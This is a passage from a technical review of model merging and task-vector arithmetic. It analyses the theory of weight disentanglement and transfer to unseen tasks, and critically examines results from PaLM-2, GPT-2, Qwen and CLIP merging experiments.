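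The property appears to come from pretraining. ViT-B/32 parents trained on the eight tasks from random weights averaged 48.5%, but their merge scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. These parents were weak, which makes the comparison with pretrained ones uneven, but the merge lost almost everything they had learned. Linearized networks failed in the same way: the parents averaged 27.8% and the merge scored 3.8%. Curvature can't explain the failure of a linear model, so the task vectors must have interfered with each other. How pretraining prevents this is an open question.

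### Training parents with orthogonal updates

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that task vectors can be added without interference when tasks rely on separate features of the network, meaning separate columns of its weight matrices. They prove that if two tasks do this and the linear formula holds, neither task's vector changes the model's output on the other task's inputs. They concede that real tasks often share features, so the guarantee often doesn't apply.

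Their practical method, OrthoReg, therefore works on the updates. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty on the change ΔW to each weight matrix:

sum over layers of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The penalty is lowest when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Each parent trains alone, so the penalty involves no comparison between tasks. The argument is that updates with this structure tend to be nearly orthogonal to those of other tasks; the task vectors did become less similar.

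The merge of eight ViT-L/14 parents rose from 84.1% to 88.2% in accuracy, and from 89% to 100% in normalized accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues take the normalized result as a sign that interference had almost disappeared. But the two results together imply that the parents' own accuracy fell from roughly 94% to 88%. The same thing happened with ViT-B/32, where the merge gained 3 points in accuracy and 16 in normalized accuracy. Both merges improved, but by much less than the rise in normalized accuracy.

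### How a merge comes to act like the right parent

If the task vectors are disentangled, the merge should behave like the relevant parent on each input, even without being given a task label. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SE-Merging*, looked for this in the network's internal features. They merged the eight CLIP parents with λ = 0.3, then fed an image to the merge and to eight models, each with just one of the task vectors at the same scale. At each layer, they checked which of the eight models had features closest to those of the merge.

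In the last layers, the matching model was almost always the one for the task that the image came from, compared with one time in eight by chance. The match was less reliable in early layers, which presumably do processing that all the tasks share. This layer-by-layer result goes further than the formal definition, which concerns only the final output.

The researchers then used the match to improve the merge. For every input, their method measures the distances to the eight models, gives more weight to the task vectors of the closer ones, and merges again. This raised average accuracy in ViT-B/32 from 70.1% to 85.0%, compared with 90.5% for the separate parents. In GPT-2, merged from parents for seven text classification tasks, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.9%, compared with 82.0% for the separate parents. The method must keep all the task vectors and run all the models on every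 input, so it loses much of the convenience of a single merged network.

Its success supports the idea that a merged model already does some sorting of its inputs. It is harder to say what sorting would achieve on an unseen task, because no parent model is the right one for it and even the closest may not help at all.

### What perfect disentanglement predicts for a new task

The second line of the definition implies that a perfectly disentangled merge gives the same output as the base model on any input that belongs to none of the parents' tasks. Its gain on an unseen task made up of such inputs is therefore exactly zero, whatever skills the parents have and however many are merged.

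The definition of perfect disentanglement holds for any choice of scales, including zero for all task vectors but one, so each parent must also match the base model outside its own task. This rules out ordinary transfer from fine-tuning as well as any extra transfer from merging. In the invented example from the first section, the best parent and the merge would both stay at the base model's 40%.

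So weight disentanglement explains well how several skills can coexist in one network, but it can't explain competence on new tasks. If merged models do improve on new tasks, they must depart from perfect disentanglement in some way that helps.

The error ξ would not reveal such a violation, because it is measured only on inputs from the parents' own tasks. In the first version of the two-weight example, task A uses the input (1, 0) and task B uses (0, 1), and the merge agrees with each parent on that parent's task. On the new input (1, 1), the base model outputs 0, each parent outputs 1 and the merge outputs 2. If the correct answer is 2, the merge has solved a task that neither parent could solve, but if it is 0, the base model was already right and the merge is worse than both parents. The changes add up in either case, so additivity alone doesn't determine whether the merge is correct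 on the new input.

### Leaky task vectors

One could reply, correctly, that real disentanglement is only approximate. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) applied each of eight ViT-B/32 parents to the other parents' images and found that its predictions differed substantially from the base model's. When they kept the house-number parent's own task vector at full strength and gradually added the other seven, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. This test is harsher than most merges, which scale all the vectors down, but it shows how much training on some tasks can affect performance on another.

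They then retrained each parent to match the base model's predictions on the other tasks' unlabelled images, while keeping its predictions on its own task. With the seven retrained vectors added, the original house-number parent still scored 94.9%. Most of the damage had evidently come from each vector's effects on tasks other than its own.

These leaks sometimes help on an unseen task. Ilharco and colleagues mention earlier work in which the vector for handwritten digits improved accuracy on house numbers, a task that also involves recognising digits. They also searched 427 public models for task vectors that would improve T5 language models already fine-tuned on a target task. The average score over four tasks rose only from 78.1 to 78.6, even though they used validation data to choose the best candidate for each task.

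Their control task points the other way. ImageNet was an unseen task for all eight CLIP parents, and fine-tuning them on other tasks lowered their average accuracy on it from 63.4% to 48.2% in ViT-B/32, and from 75.5% to 72.6% in ViT-L/14. Approximate disentanglement makes transfer to an unseen task possible, but it gives no reason to expect that transfer to improve accuracy rather than reduce it. That depends on how the new task relates to the old ones, which is also what task analogies and the theorem on out-of-domain tasks are about.

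### Overlapping inputs in language

Another reply is that the assumption of separate inputs for each task may not hold for language tasks, though it is reasonable for photographs of cars and handwritten digits. The domain of a parent model trained on summarization could be the articles in its training set, all news articles, or any text. If it is any text, almost every language task falls within it, and the prediction of zero gain no longer applies.

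If the new task's inputs fall within the domain of just one parent, the merged model should answer as that parent would with its task vector scaled as it is in the merge. Any transfer to the new task would then come from that parent's fine-tuning, so the merged model could match the parent at the same scale but not outperform it.

Weight disentanglement is defined for separate domains, so it doesn't cover inputs that fall within two. A question in Thai, for example, could belong both to the domain of a parent that answers English questions and to the domain of one that summarizes Thai text. If the parents respond differently, the merged model can't match both. Combining skills is most interesting in these cases of overlap. Redrawing the domains after seeing which inputs each vector affects wouldn't help, because the rule about inputs outside the domains would then be true by construction.

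Recent training methods offer a way to test whether leaks produce the transfer. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*, penalize a parent during fine-tuning for changing the base model's outputs on general data that has nothing to do with its task. One version of the penalty is

average over x of ‖f(x; θ₀ + τ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

with x drawn from ImageNet for image models. For language models, they apply the same idea to the network's final hidden features on Wikipedia text. In ViT-B/32 this version raised the accuracy of the eight-task merge from 70.3% to 82.2%. In Llama-3-8B, with LoRA adapters for eight language tasks, it raised the average score from 62.8% to 74.5%.

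Those gains are on the parents' own tasks. The penalty discourages the changes that could make a parent useful on other tasks. If leaks are the source of transfer, merges made with the penalty should therefore gain less than ordinary ones on unseen tasks where ordinary merging helps. If they gain just as much, the transfer must have some other source.

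## When can a sum of task vectors solve a task outside its training set?

A perfectly disentangled merge gains nothing on a new task, so any gain must come from overlap between that task and the parent models' training tasks. Whether there is a gain depends on the size and sign of the overlap.

### A linear example

Take a model with three weights w that answers yes to an input x when w·x is positive. The weights start at zero. Training on one task gives the task vector (1, 0, 0), and training on another gives (0, 1, 0). The best weights for a new task are (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), a vector of length 1.

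Each parent has a cosine of 0.60 with this target. Their sum, (1, 1, 0), has a cosine of 1.2/√2, or 0.85. If the inputs point evenly in all directions, the share of wrong answers equals the angle between a model's weights and the target, divided by 180 degrees. Each parent therefore gets about 70% of the new task right, and the merged model gets 82%. The merged model beats both parents because each parent supplies a part of the target that the other lacks. No other coefficients would do better, since neither parent changed the third weight.

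If the target is (0, 0, 1) instead, both parents have a cosine of zero with it. Every weighted sum of them does too, so no combination does better than chance.

For a target of (0.6, −0.6, 0.53), the first parent still has a cosine of 0.60, but the plain sum has a cosine of zero, so merging loses the first parent's alignment with the target. Subtracting the second task vector instead of adding it gives (1, −1, 0) and brings the cosine back to 0.85. But the parents are the same as before, so choosing the negative coefficient requires some information about the target.

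Unrelated parents also do harm, though less. If we add a fourth weight that the original target doesn't use, and a third parent that changed only that weight, the plain sum gets longer without moving any further toward the target. Its cosine with the target drops from 0.85 to 0.69.

### The same idea in a small transformer

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a transformer with a single attention layer followed by a small two-layer network. The attention layer determines how much weight each part of the input gets.

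The data is artificial. Each input is a sequence of tokens, and each task has its own pattern μ, a vector of length 1. Some tokens equal μ, some equal −μ, and the rest are irrelevant vectors at right angles to μ. The correct label is +1 if μ appears more often than −μ, and −1 otherwise. Fine-tuning trains the attention layer to focus on the μ and −μ tokens, and the layers after it to respond to the two in opposite ways.

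The parents' patterns μ₁, … μₙ are at right angles to each other. The new task has the pattern

μ′ = γ₁μ₁ + … + γₙμₙ + κμ⊥

where γᵢ is the new task's overlap with parent i's task and κμ⊥ is the part that no parent covers. In the first linear example, the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.6, and κ is 0.53. The merged model is θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ, with a separate coefficient for each parent. The theorem guarantees a small error on the new task if three conditions hold:

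- at least one overlap γᵢ is not zero
- the sums λ₁γ₁ + … + λₙγₙ and λ₁γ₁² + … + λₙγₙ² are both at least 1 + c
- |λᵢ|β is at most c for every parent

Here c is a number between 0 and 1, and β is a small number that reflects how much error each task vector introduces. The first sum measures how strongly the later layers respond to the new pattern. The second measures how strongly attention focuses on the pattern. The overlaps are squared in the second sum because attention compares pairs of tokens that both contain the pattern.

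If both overlaps are 0.6, setting both coefficients to 1 gives sums of 1.2 and 0.72, so the second sum is too small. Coefficients of 1.5 give 1.8 and 1.08, which is enough if β is below about 0.05. A coefficient of 1.5 is large by practical standards, since scales between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best in the image experiments of Ilharco and colleagues. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a merge that fails them may still work.

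The theorem doesn't show that merging is needed. With a coefficient of 3, the first parent alone also gives sums of 1.8 and 1.08. Adding a second overlapping parent halves the required coefficient, which matters because the third condition limits how large the coefficient can be. A single parent with an overlap of only 0.1 would need a coefficient above 100.

Unlike in the linear example, the uncovered part of the pattern does no harm as long as the coefficients can be large enough. The irrelevant tokens are at right angles to all the parents' patterns, so large coefficients amplify a faint response to the new pattern without amplifying a response to anything else. But real inputs are full of distractions that partly resemble what a parent learned to detect.

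Subtracting task vectors works less well than adding them. Subtracting one reverses the response of the later layers, as intended, but it also turns attention away from the pattern. With overlaps of 0.6 and −0.6, coefficients of equal size and opposite sign make the second sum zero. If all the overlaps are the same negative number, no coefficients satisfy the conditions on both sums.

### The coloured-digit test

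Li and colleagues tested the theorem with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large set of photographs. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and every digit was coloured red or green. In the first parent's training data, 85% of odd digits and 15% of even digits were red. The figures were 5% and 95% in the second parent's data, and 90% and 10% in the target task. The first parent had therefore learned roughly the right link between colour and label, and the second had learned the opposite.

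| Model | λ₁ | λ₂ | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 1 | 0 | 88.10% |
| Second parent | 0 | 1 | 45.06% |
| Best merge found | 1.2 | −0.6 | 91.74% |
| Model trained on the target | – | – | 92.21% |

The merge beat its best parent by 3.6 points and came within half a point of direct training. The negative coefficient is consistent with the third linear example, since the estimated overlaps with the target were 0.792 and −0.637.

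The match with the theorem is looser. The best coefficients give sums of 1.33 and 0.51, and the second is well below 1. Li and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1 + c to 0.2 + c here, arguing that real classifiers may need a smaller margin than the theory assumes. The first parent alone also passes the lowered threshold, so the condition separates good models from bad ones but doesn't explain why the merge did better than its best parent. The plain sum of the two task vectors fails, with a first sum of only 0.16. The overlaps are rough estimates. Their squares add up to 1.03, although the total cannot exceed 1 when the parents are at right angles.

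The experiment also used a lot of information about the target task. The researchers tried 26 values for each coefficient, 676 combinations in all, and scored them on the target task. To estimate the overlaps, they compared each parent's outputs with those of a model trained on the target, and anyone who has that model doesn't need the merge. The experiment shows that good coefficients exist, which is a weaker claim than zero-shot transfer.

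The target task may also have required little new skill. A rule that labels every red digit odd, regardless of its shape, would score 90%, and the merged model and the directly trained model each scored only about two points higher. Subtracting the parent that had learned the opposite rule may mostly have strengthened the merged model's reliance on colour.

A merge of parents this different does poorly on the parents' own tasks. In a separate test, one parent's odd digits were 95% red and the other's were 5% red. At the best scale for the second task vector, the merge scored 79.5% and 62.5% on the two tasks, 17 and 34 points below the parents. This agrees with another of the theorems, under which no scale works for both tasks when their patterns point in opposing directions.

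### Measuring overlap between real tasks

The theory starts from a base model with tiny random weights, so it does not cover pretraining, which merging depends on heavily in practice. It also gives each task exactly one pattern. Nobody knows what the patterns would be for summarization or translation, or whether such tasks can be written as weighted sums of others.

*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a related theorem that compares task vectors directly, without using patterns. If training on the new task would produce a vector similar enough to a known one, some combination of the known vectors comes close to the loss of direct training. Checking this condition also requires a model trained on the new task, so in practice people have to guess how similar the vectors are.

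Common sense seems to be a fair guide to which tasks are related. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes the similarity that a model like CLIP computes between images and class names, and compared these changes across eight image tasks. Within one model, the average cosine between two tasks was 0.23. The cosine was 0.57 between two sets of satellite photographs and −0.15 between cars and scenes. In the CLIP experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, the task vectors themselves also had their largest cosines among the digit-reading tasks and between the two satellite tasks.

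Overlap also predicts side effects in a language model. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector made from one of the Harry Potter books. The model's score for reproducing that book fell by 37%. Its score fell by 35% on the other Harry Potter book, which had an estimated overlap of 0.50 with the subtracted book, and by 15% on *Pride and Prejudice*, which had an estimated overlap of 0.24. The score fell more for the book with more overlap, as predicted, but this is only two comparisons, and the model had trained on all three books. The test shows that a task vector's effects spread to related material, though the effect here was forgetting.

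Park and Cho report a case where combining edits worked, though their edits reproduce a change in image–text similarity instead of adding weight changes. They combined edits from two tasks and tested the result on a related set of satellite images that neither edit had used. Accuracy rose by 4.8 to 7.7 points, depending on which models supplied the edits, but most of the gain came from one edit. When both edits came from the same type of model, different from the one being edited, the combination scored 76.1%, compared with 75.5% for the first edit alone. An edit made from the new dataset itself reached 90.2%. Training on a related task clearly helped with the new dataset, but adding a second related task helped little.

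### Task analogies

In the linear example, the difficulty was knowing which coefficient should be negative. A task analogy is a way to decide this in advance, from how the tasks are related. If A is to B as C is to D, Ilharco and colleagues estimate the missing task vector as

τ(D) ≈ τ(C) + τ(B) − τ(A)

This would be exactly right if every task vector were the sum of a part for the skill and a part for the domain. In the Yelp classifier from the first section, the Amazon sentiment vector would be s + a, where s stands for sentiment classification and a for Amazon reviews. The two text vectors would be t + y for Yelp and t + a for Amazon, where t stands for predicting text. Then

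(s + a) + (t + y) − (t + a) = s + y

which is sentiment classification on Yelp. The formula misses anything that is specific to the combination, such as a word that is praise in a restaurant review and a complaint in a product review.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this in both directions with three sizes of the T5 language model. They trained the "other dataset" model on labelled reviews from the dataset that was not the target. The table gives accuracy in percent.

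| Target | Model | Trained on the other dataset | Task analogy | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | T5-small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Yelp | T5-base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp | T5-large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon | T5-small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon | T5-base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon | T5-large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

The analogy beat the sentiment parent in all six cases, by 0.9 points on average, and closed a little more than half of the gap to direct training. This comparison is better than most because the baseline is the parent that already has the skill. But the researchers used validation data to choose two scales, one for the sentiment vector and one for the two text vectors, from 121 combinations. One combination, 1 and 0, reproduces the sentiment parent, so the chosen model could not do worse than that parent on the validation data. If the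 validation reviews came from the target dataset, their labels also helped to build the model.

The second experiment used photographs and sketches of 125 kinds of object. The researchers split the classes into two halves, which gave four tasks, and estimated each task's vector from the other three. To classify sketches of lions, for instance, one would add the vectors for sketches of dogs and photographs of lions, then subtract the one for photographs of dogs. Across three CLIP models, the estimated vectors raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the base model, about as much as collecting and labelling 100 training images. The gain averaged 6.3 points on sketches but only 0.5 on photographs, which CLIP already classified well.

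A third experiment has the most striking results but is the hardest to interpret. The researchers collected 50 images each of kings, queens, men and women, and estimated the vector for each category from the other three. Accuracy on the missing category rose from 0% to between 30% and 94% in the two smaller CLIP models, and to at least 96% in the largest. Accuracy started at 0% by design. The researchers trained each parent to label its category "something", so that CLIP could not rely on what it already knew, and tested the models on a choice between that label and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, nearly all of which are animals or objects. A parent trained to label queens "something" might well label kings "something" too, even without the analogy. The researchers did not report how accurate each parent was on its own.

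### Does the subtraction help?

Park and Cho ran the comparison that was missing from the experiment with photographs and sketches. They used six types of image–text model and DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in several styles. In one version, they split the classes randomly into two halves and paired each half with both photographs and sketches. In the other, designed to favour analogies, they paired natural objects and manufactured objects with both photographs and paintings. Each model was tested once on each of the four tasks as the target, giving 24 tests per version. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ordinary task vectors.

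| Model | Photographs and sketches | Photographs and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.99 | 87.88 |
| Parent with the target's classes, in the other style | 90.63 | 88.47 |
| Parent with the target's style, on the other classes | 90.80 | 88.70 |
| Full analogy | 90.90 | 88.61 |
| Sum of those two parents, nothing subtracted | 91.05 | 88.88 |
| Model trained on the target | 92.17 | 90.76 |

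The analogy beat the base model by 0.9 and 0.7 points. It gained 0.1 points over the parent that shared the target's style in one version and lost 0.1 in the other. Leaving out the subtraction improved both averages, but the sum was still only about 0.1 points ahead of whichever parent did better in each test, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

This is only a partial refutation. Training on the target itself gained only two or three points, so an analogy had little room to show an effect. The original experiment left more room, since CLIP began at around 70% on many of the sketches. Park and Cho also fixed the strength in advance instead of tuning it. When Ilharco and colleagues varied the three coefficients separately, the best values averaged 0.32 for the two added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one. If subtraction had been useless there, its best coefficient should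 have been close to zero.

The sentiment experiment is better evidence for analogies than the image experiment, because its merged model beat the relevant parent model. For images, the simpler explanation is that the new task overlaps with one or two of the parent tasks, and fine-tuning on either of them already helps.

### Adding log-probabilities

Weight arithmetic is hard to analyse partly because the weights affect the output so indirectly. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, study the same arithmetic on the outputs of language models. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token y a probability. Their rule combines the base model's probabilities p₀ with those of n fine-tuned models:

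log p(y) = log p₀(y) + Σ [log pᵢ(y) − log p₀(y)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Otherwise, this is the task arithmetic formula at λ = 1, with log-probabilities in place of weights.

Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 10%. If one parent raises it to 90% and the other leaves it at 10%, the combination gives 90%, the same as the first parent. If both parents raise it to 50%, the combination also gives 90%, which is higher than either parent's probability.

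Kumar and colleagues prove that the rule combines skills correctly if, at every step of the output, at most one parent differs from the base model and the text so far determines which one. Their example is a trigonometry proof that needs two identities, sin²x + cos²x = 1 and sec²x − tan²x = 1. One parent can apply the first identity, another can apply the second, and the base model handles the algebra. The combined model would then use the right parent at each step and could finish the proof, which neither parent could do alone.

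Weight disentanglement requires separate inputs for each task, but here only the steps have to be separate, and a single new problem can draw on both parents. However, the theorem assumes that each parent behaves properly throughout such a problem, including after steps that only the other parent can take. A parent trained on one identity may never have been trained on a half-finished proof that used the other. The theorem therefore assumes much of the generalization that needs explaining.

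A toy experiment met the assumption almost by construction. The researchers trained three tiny transformers on random strings of 16 characters. One copied the string, another changed every A to K, and a third changed every M to B. The combined model made both changes correctly in every string they tested. About one random string in five contains both A and M, so each of the two letter-changing models had already been trained to leave the other's letter unchanged.

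They also tried the rule on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with one parent fine-tuned for mathematics and one for coding. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base model | Coding parent | Mathematics parent | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
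| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combination beat the coding parent on both coding benchmarks but scored nine points below the mathematics parent on GSM8K. On HumanEval+, the mathematics parent scored ten points above the base model, so the parents' skills overlapped and both contributed. This overlap helps explain the gain, but it doesn't fit the assumption that the parents act at separate steps. One parent or the other had been trained on each skill, so the experiment doesn't test a new task.

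It also doesn't test merging, because it runs all three models for every token. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding weights is equivalent to adding outputs only for linear models. For other networks, they note a resemblance to weight disentanglement. The two kinds of arithmetic would also give the same result if a language model's raw output scores, or logits, changed in proportion to changes in its weights, because logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant at each step. Dai and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2 suggest that whole models are too nonlinear for this to hold more than approximately.

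With more than two parents, the method failed. The combination often wrote what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the parents differed on when to stop. The theorem requires that decision to belong to just one parent, but every parent has to make it.

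## How much do merged models improve on tasks held out from training?

If transfer depends on overlap between old and new tasks, only experiments can show how much transfer occurs, because nobody can tell in advance how much real tasks overlap. The largest controlled study of this question so far appears to be Yadav and colleagues' October 2024 paper on scale. Its models are now old, but later studies have tended to use smaller ones.

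### The PaLM-2 experiments

Yadav and colleagues used PaLM-2 at four sizes, with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters (1B to 64B). At each size, they used both the pretrained model and a version they had trained further to follow instructions. From each of these eight base models they fine-tuned eight parents, one per task category. They then merged 2, 4, 6 or 8 parents at a time by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, or DARE combined with TIES. They made three random draws of parents for each combination of base model, number of parents and method, for a total of 384 merges.

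They tested every merge on seven datasets from the four held-out categories and divided its scores by the base model's. They report 128 of these ratios, each averaged over the three draws. Of these, 103 are above 1, eight are exactly 1 and 17 are below 1, so merging usually helps, but most gains are small. Apart from the 64B model without instruction tuning, no base model gained more than 18% from any merge.

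The table gives the ratios for task arithmetic with all eight parents, next to those for a multitask model trained on all eight categories.

| Size | Merge, instruction-tuned base | Multitask, instruction-tuned base | Merge, plain base | Multitask, plain base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 8B | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 24B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| 64B | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.72 |

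Merging produced the largest gains with the plain 64B model, ranging from 15% to 36% depending on the method and the number of parents. Yadav and colleagues put the typical gain at about 30% and attribute it to the base model's weak zero-shot performance. The multitask column supports this explanation. Five of the seven held-out datasets offer only two answers, so guessing scores 50%. A score on such a dataset can rise by 72% only if it starts below about 58%, so the plain model was probably not far above guessing on many of these questions.

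In the same column, merging raised scores much less than joint training on the eight categories did. Joint training raised the plain 64B model's score by 72%, about twice as much as merging did. At 24B, merging achieved about a sixth of the gain from joint training, and at 8B none of it.

Most of the losses also came from plain base models. The plain 24B model accounts for 11 of the 17 ratios below 1. Averaging all eight parents cut its held-out score to 0.83 of the base model's, while task arithmetic with the same parents gave 1.08. The choice of method hardly mattered for the instruction-tuned 64B model, where the four methods came within 0.01 of each other for any given number of parents.

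Adding parents helped the two larger instruction-tuned models. With task arithmetic, going from two parents to eight raised the ratio from 1.05 to 1.18 at 24B and from 1.00 to 1.09 at 64B. At 8B, the ratio fell slightly, from 1.06 to 1.03. Without instruction tuning, the number of parents made no consistent difference.

### The win over multitask training

Merges of large instruction-tuned parents outscored the multitask model only at 64B, where merges of six parents scored 1.06 and merges of eight scored 1.09 or 1.10, against 1.05 for the multitask model. At 24B the best merge matched the multitask model, and at the two smaller sizes the multitask model scored clearly higher. The study's claim that these merges "often generalize better" than multitask models therefore somewhat overstates how often this happened.

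Merging overtook joint training because its gain shrank less as model size increased. Between 24B and 64B, the merged model's gain fell from 18% to 9%, while the multitask model's fell from 18% to 5%. Both gains may have shrunk because a stronger base model leaves less room for improvement, but this does not explain why the multitask model's gain shrank more.

I would not put much weight on a difference of four or five hundredths here.

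All three random draws select the same eight parents, so they add no information about these merges. The result compares one set of parents with one multitask model on seven datasets, with no estimate of how much either score would change if the training were repeated. A different data mixture or a longer run might have reversed the result.

### Smaller language models

Later language studies are smaller but give more detail about individual tasks. In *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) merged four GPT-2 parents trained on grammatical acceptability, entailment, paraphrase, and matching questions to answers. They held out three datasets, which covered duplicate questions, entailment again, and the sentiment of film reviews. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 63.2%, 52.7% and 50.9% on these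 three for the original GPT-2. The two papers give almost identical scores for the individual parents, so it should be fair to compare results between them.

The TIES merge scored 70.4% on duplicate questions, 57.0% on entailment and 51.3% on sentiment. It improved on the first two, which both closely resemble a parent's task. Spotting duplicate questions, for example, is a form of paraphrase detection. Sentiment was the only new type of task, and no merge scored above 52% on it, where guessing would score about 50%. Task arithmetic and DARE also improved on duplicate questions, but their averages over the three datasets, 53.8% and 54.2%, were below GPT-2's 55.6%.

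Guo and colleagues also merged two models fine-tuned from Qwen-14B, one for a broad knowledge exam (MMLU) and one for questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The unseen task was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Their table doesn't list a score for the base model, but T-Switch, one of the methods they compare, uses the base model for unseen tasks and scored 80.7%. The ordinary merges scored 84.9% to 86.0%, and a model trained on BBQ scored 94.5%. The merges therefore improved on the base model, but without BBQ scores for the two fine-tuned models, we can't tell whether one of them alone produced the gain.

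Many papers compare merging methods only with each other, which can identify the best merge but doesn't show whether any merge is better than the base model. For example, *To See a World in a Spark of Neuron* (Fang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports as its headline result on six held-out language datasets that a new method beats the strongest rival merge by 0.7 points with T5-base and 0.5 with T5-large.

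### Merging whatever is publicly available

In all these experiments, researchers trained the parent models on separate tasks, but people who merge models in practice usually download the parents. For *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). For each model, they merged 15 random subsets each of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, and the full set of 12. They tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks ranging from common sense to medical exams.

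These tasks are not strictly unseen, because nobody controlled what the 12 versions had trained on. But Hitit and colleagues compare each merge with the best single model that went into it, which the PaLM-2 study does not do.

Of the six methods tested, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably produced merged models that had higher average performance than every model that went into them, and the gains were limited. The other five, including three recent ones that work on the main directions of each weight matrix, mostly brought no notable improvement even over the base model.

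The settings may explain part of the contrast. Hitit and colleagues ran task arithmetic at λ = 1, which adds every task vector at full strength. They ran TIES at λ = 0.1 and kept only the largest 10% of each task vector, so the merged model stayed very close to the base and couldn't improve on it much. They had settled on these values beforehand, so stronger TIES merges may well have done worse, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the formulas from the effect of the settings.

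### Image models often get worse

For image models, the natural comparison is CLIP itself, which can classify images into categories it was never fine-tuned on. In *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank*, Cho and Jang (2026) merged LoRA parents for the usual eight image tasks and tested the merges on four others: CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories), flowers, pets and STL-10 (ten kinds of common objects and animals). Guo and colleagues merged six of the usual eight parents and held out satellite scenes and house numbers. Qiu and colleagues merged five and held out traffic signs, handwritten digits and textures.

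The table sets CLIP's own accuracy beside the lowest and highest accuracy among the single merged models in each study, in percent.

| Unseen dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Merges, ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Merges, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 64.6 | 43.8–59.1 | 76.1 | 57.3–67.4 |
| Flowers | 66.2 | 60.1–62.5 | 79.4 | 65.7–74.6 |
| Pets | 87.7 | 82.1–85.8 | 93.3 | 83.5–92.6 |
| STL-10 | 96.8 | 95.7–96.3 | 99.4 | 98.3–99.0 |
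| Satellite scenes | 60.6 | 48.8–60.4 | 71.3 | 59.9–71.9 |
| House numbers | 23.5 | 42.5–60.7 | 58.5 | 64.8–78.6 |
| Signs, digits and textures (average) | 41.8 | 50.3–53.2 | – | – |

The original CLIP beats the merged models in all of the first four rows. Cho and Jang tried seven merging methods on two sizes of CLIP, and all 56 results are below CLIP's own. Their tables include CLIP's scores, but their discussion compares the merges only with each other and presents their new method's lead as stronger generalization. Their method loses less accuracy than the other merges, but it doesn't improve on CLIP. With ViT-B/32, it averages 75.9% on the four datasets, against 71.1% for task arithmetic and 78.8% for unmerged CLIP. It scored below CLIP even though they seem to have tuned its one free setting on validation images from all 12 tasks, including the four unseen ones.

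House numbers are the clear exception. All 12 merges in the study by Guo and colleagues beat CLIP on them, some by a wide margin. One of the merged models had been trained on handwritten digits, and CLIP reads digits badly, so there was a relevant skill to transfer and plenty of room to improve. The base score of 23.5% for ViT-B/32 looks low, since the other two studies report about 31.5%, but even the weakest merge scores well above 31.5%.

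On satellite scenes, 11 of the 12 merges did worse than CLIP, which is harder to explain. One of the merged parents was trained on another set of satellite photographs, and the overlap measurements in the previous section suggest that the two tasks are closely related. Having one related parent is evidently not enough when the other five move the weights in different directions.

Guo and colleagues also propose a method that stores compressed versions of the parents' changes. For a new task, it weights these changes by how similar the task's class names are to those of the old tasks. With ViT-B/32, the best version averaged 55.5% on the two unseen datasets, compared with 42.1% for the original model. Almost all of that gain came from house numbers, as the score on satellite scenes rose by less than a point.

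In the last row of the table, the merged models again beat CLIP on unseen tasks, by an average of 8 to 11 points. Qiu and colleagues leave CLIP's own score out of this comparison, but another of their tables gives 32.6% for signs, 48.3% for handwritten digits and 44.4% for textures, an average of 41.8%. This time house numbers were among the parents' tasks and handwritten digits were unseen, so the two digit tasks have swapped roles. A rise in accuracy on handwritten digits alone, to somewhere between 74% and 83%, would account for the whole gain. The paper gives only the merged models' average, so we can't tell whether signs and textures improved as well.

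### Averaging out noise, or covering more skills?

Why do merges of language models gain more often than merges of image models, and why did more parents help the large PaLM-2 models? Yadav and colleagues suggest that merging many parents averages out noise. Suppose each task vector is the sum of a part s that all the parents share and a part eᵢ that is peculiar to one parent:

τᵢ = s + eᵢ

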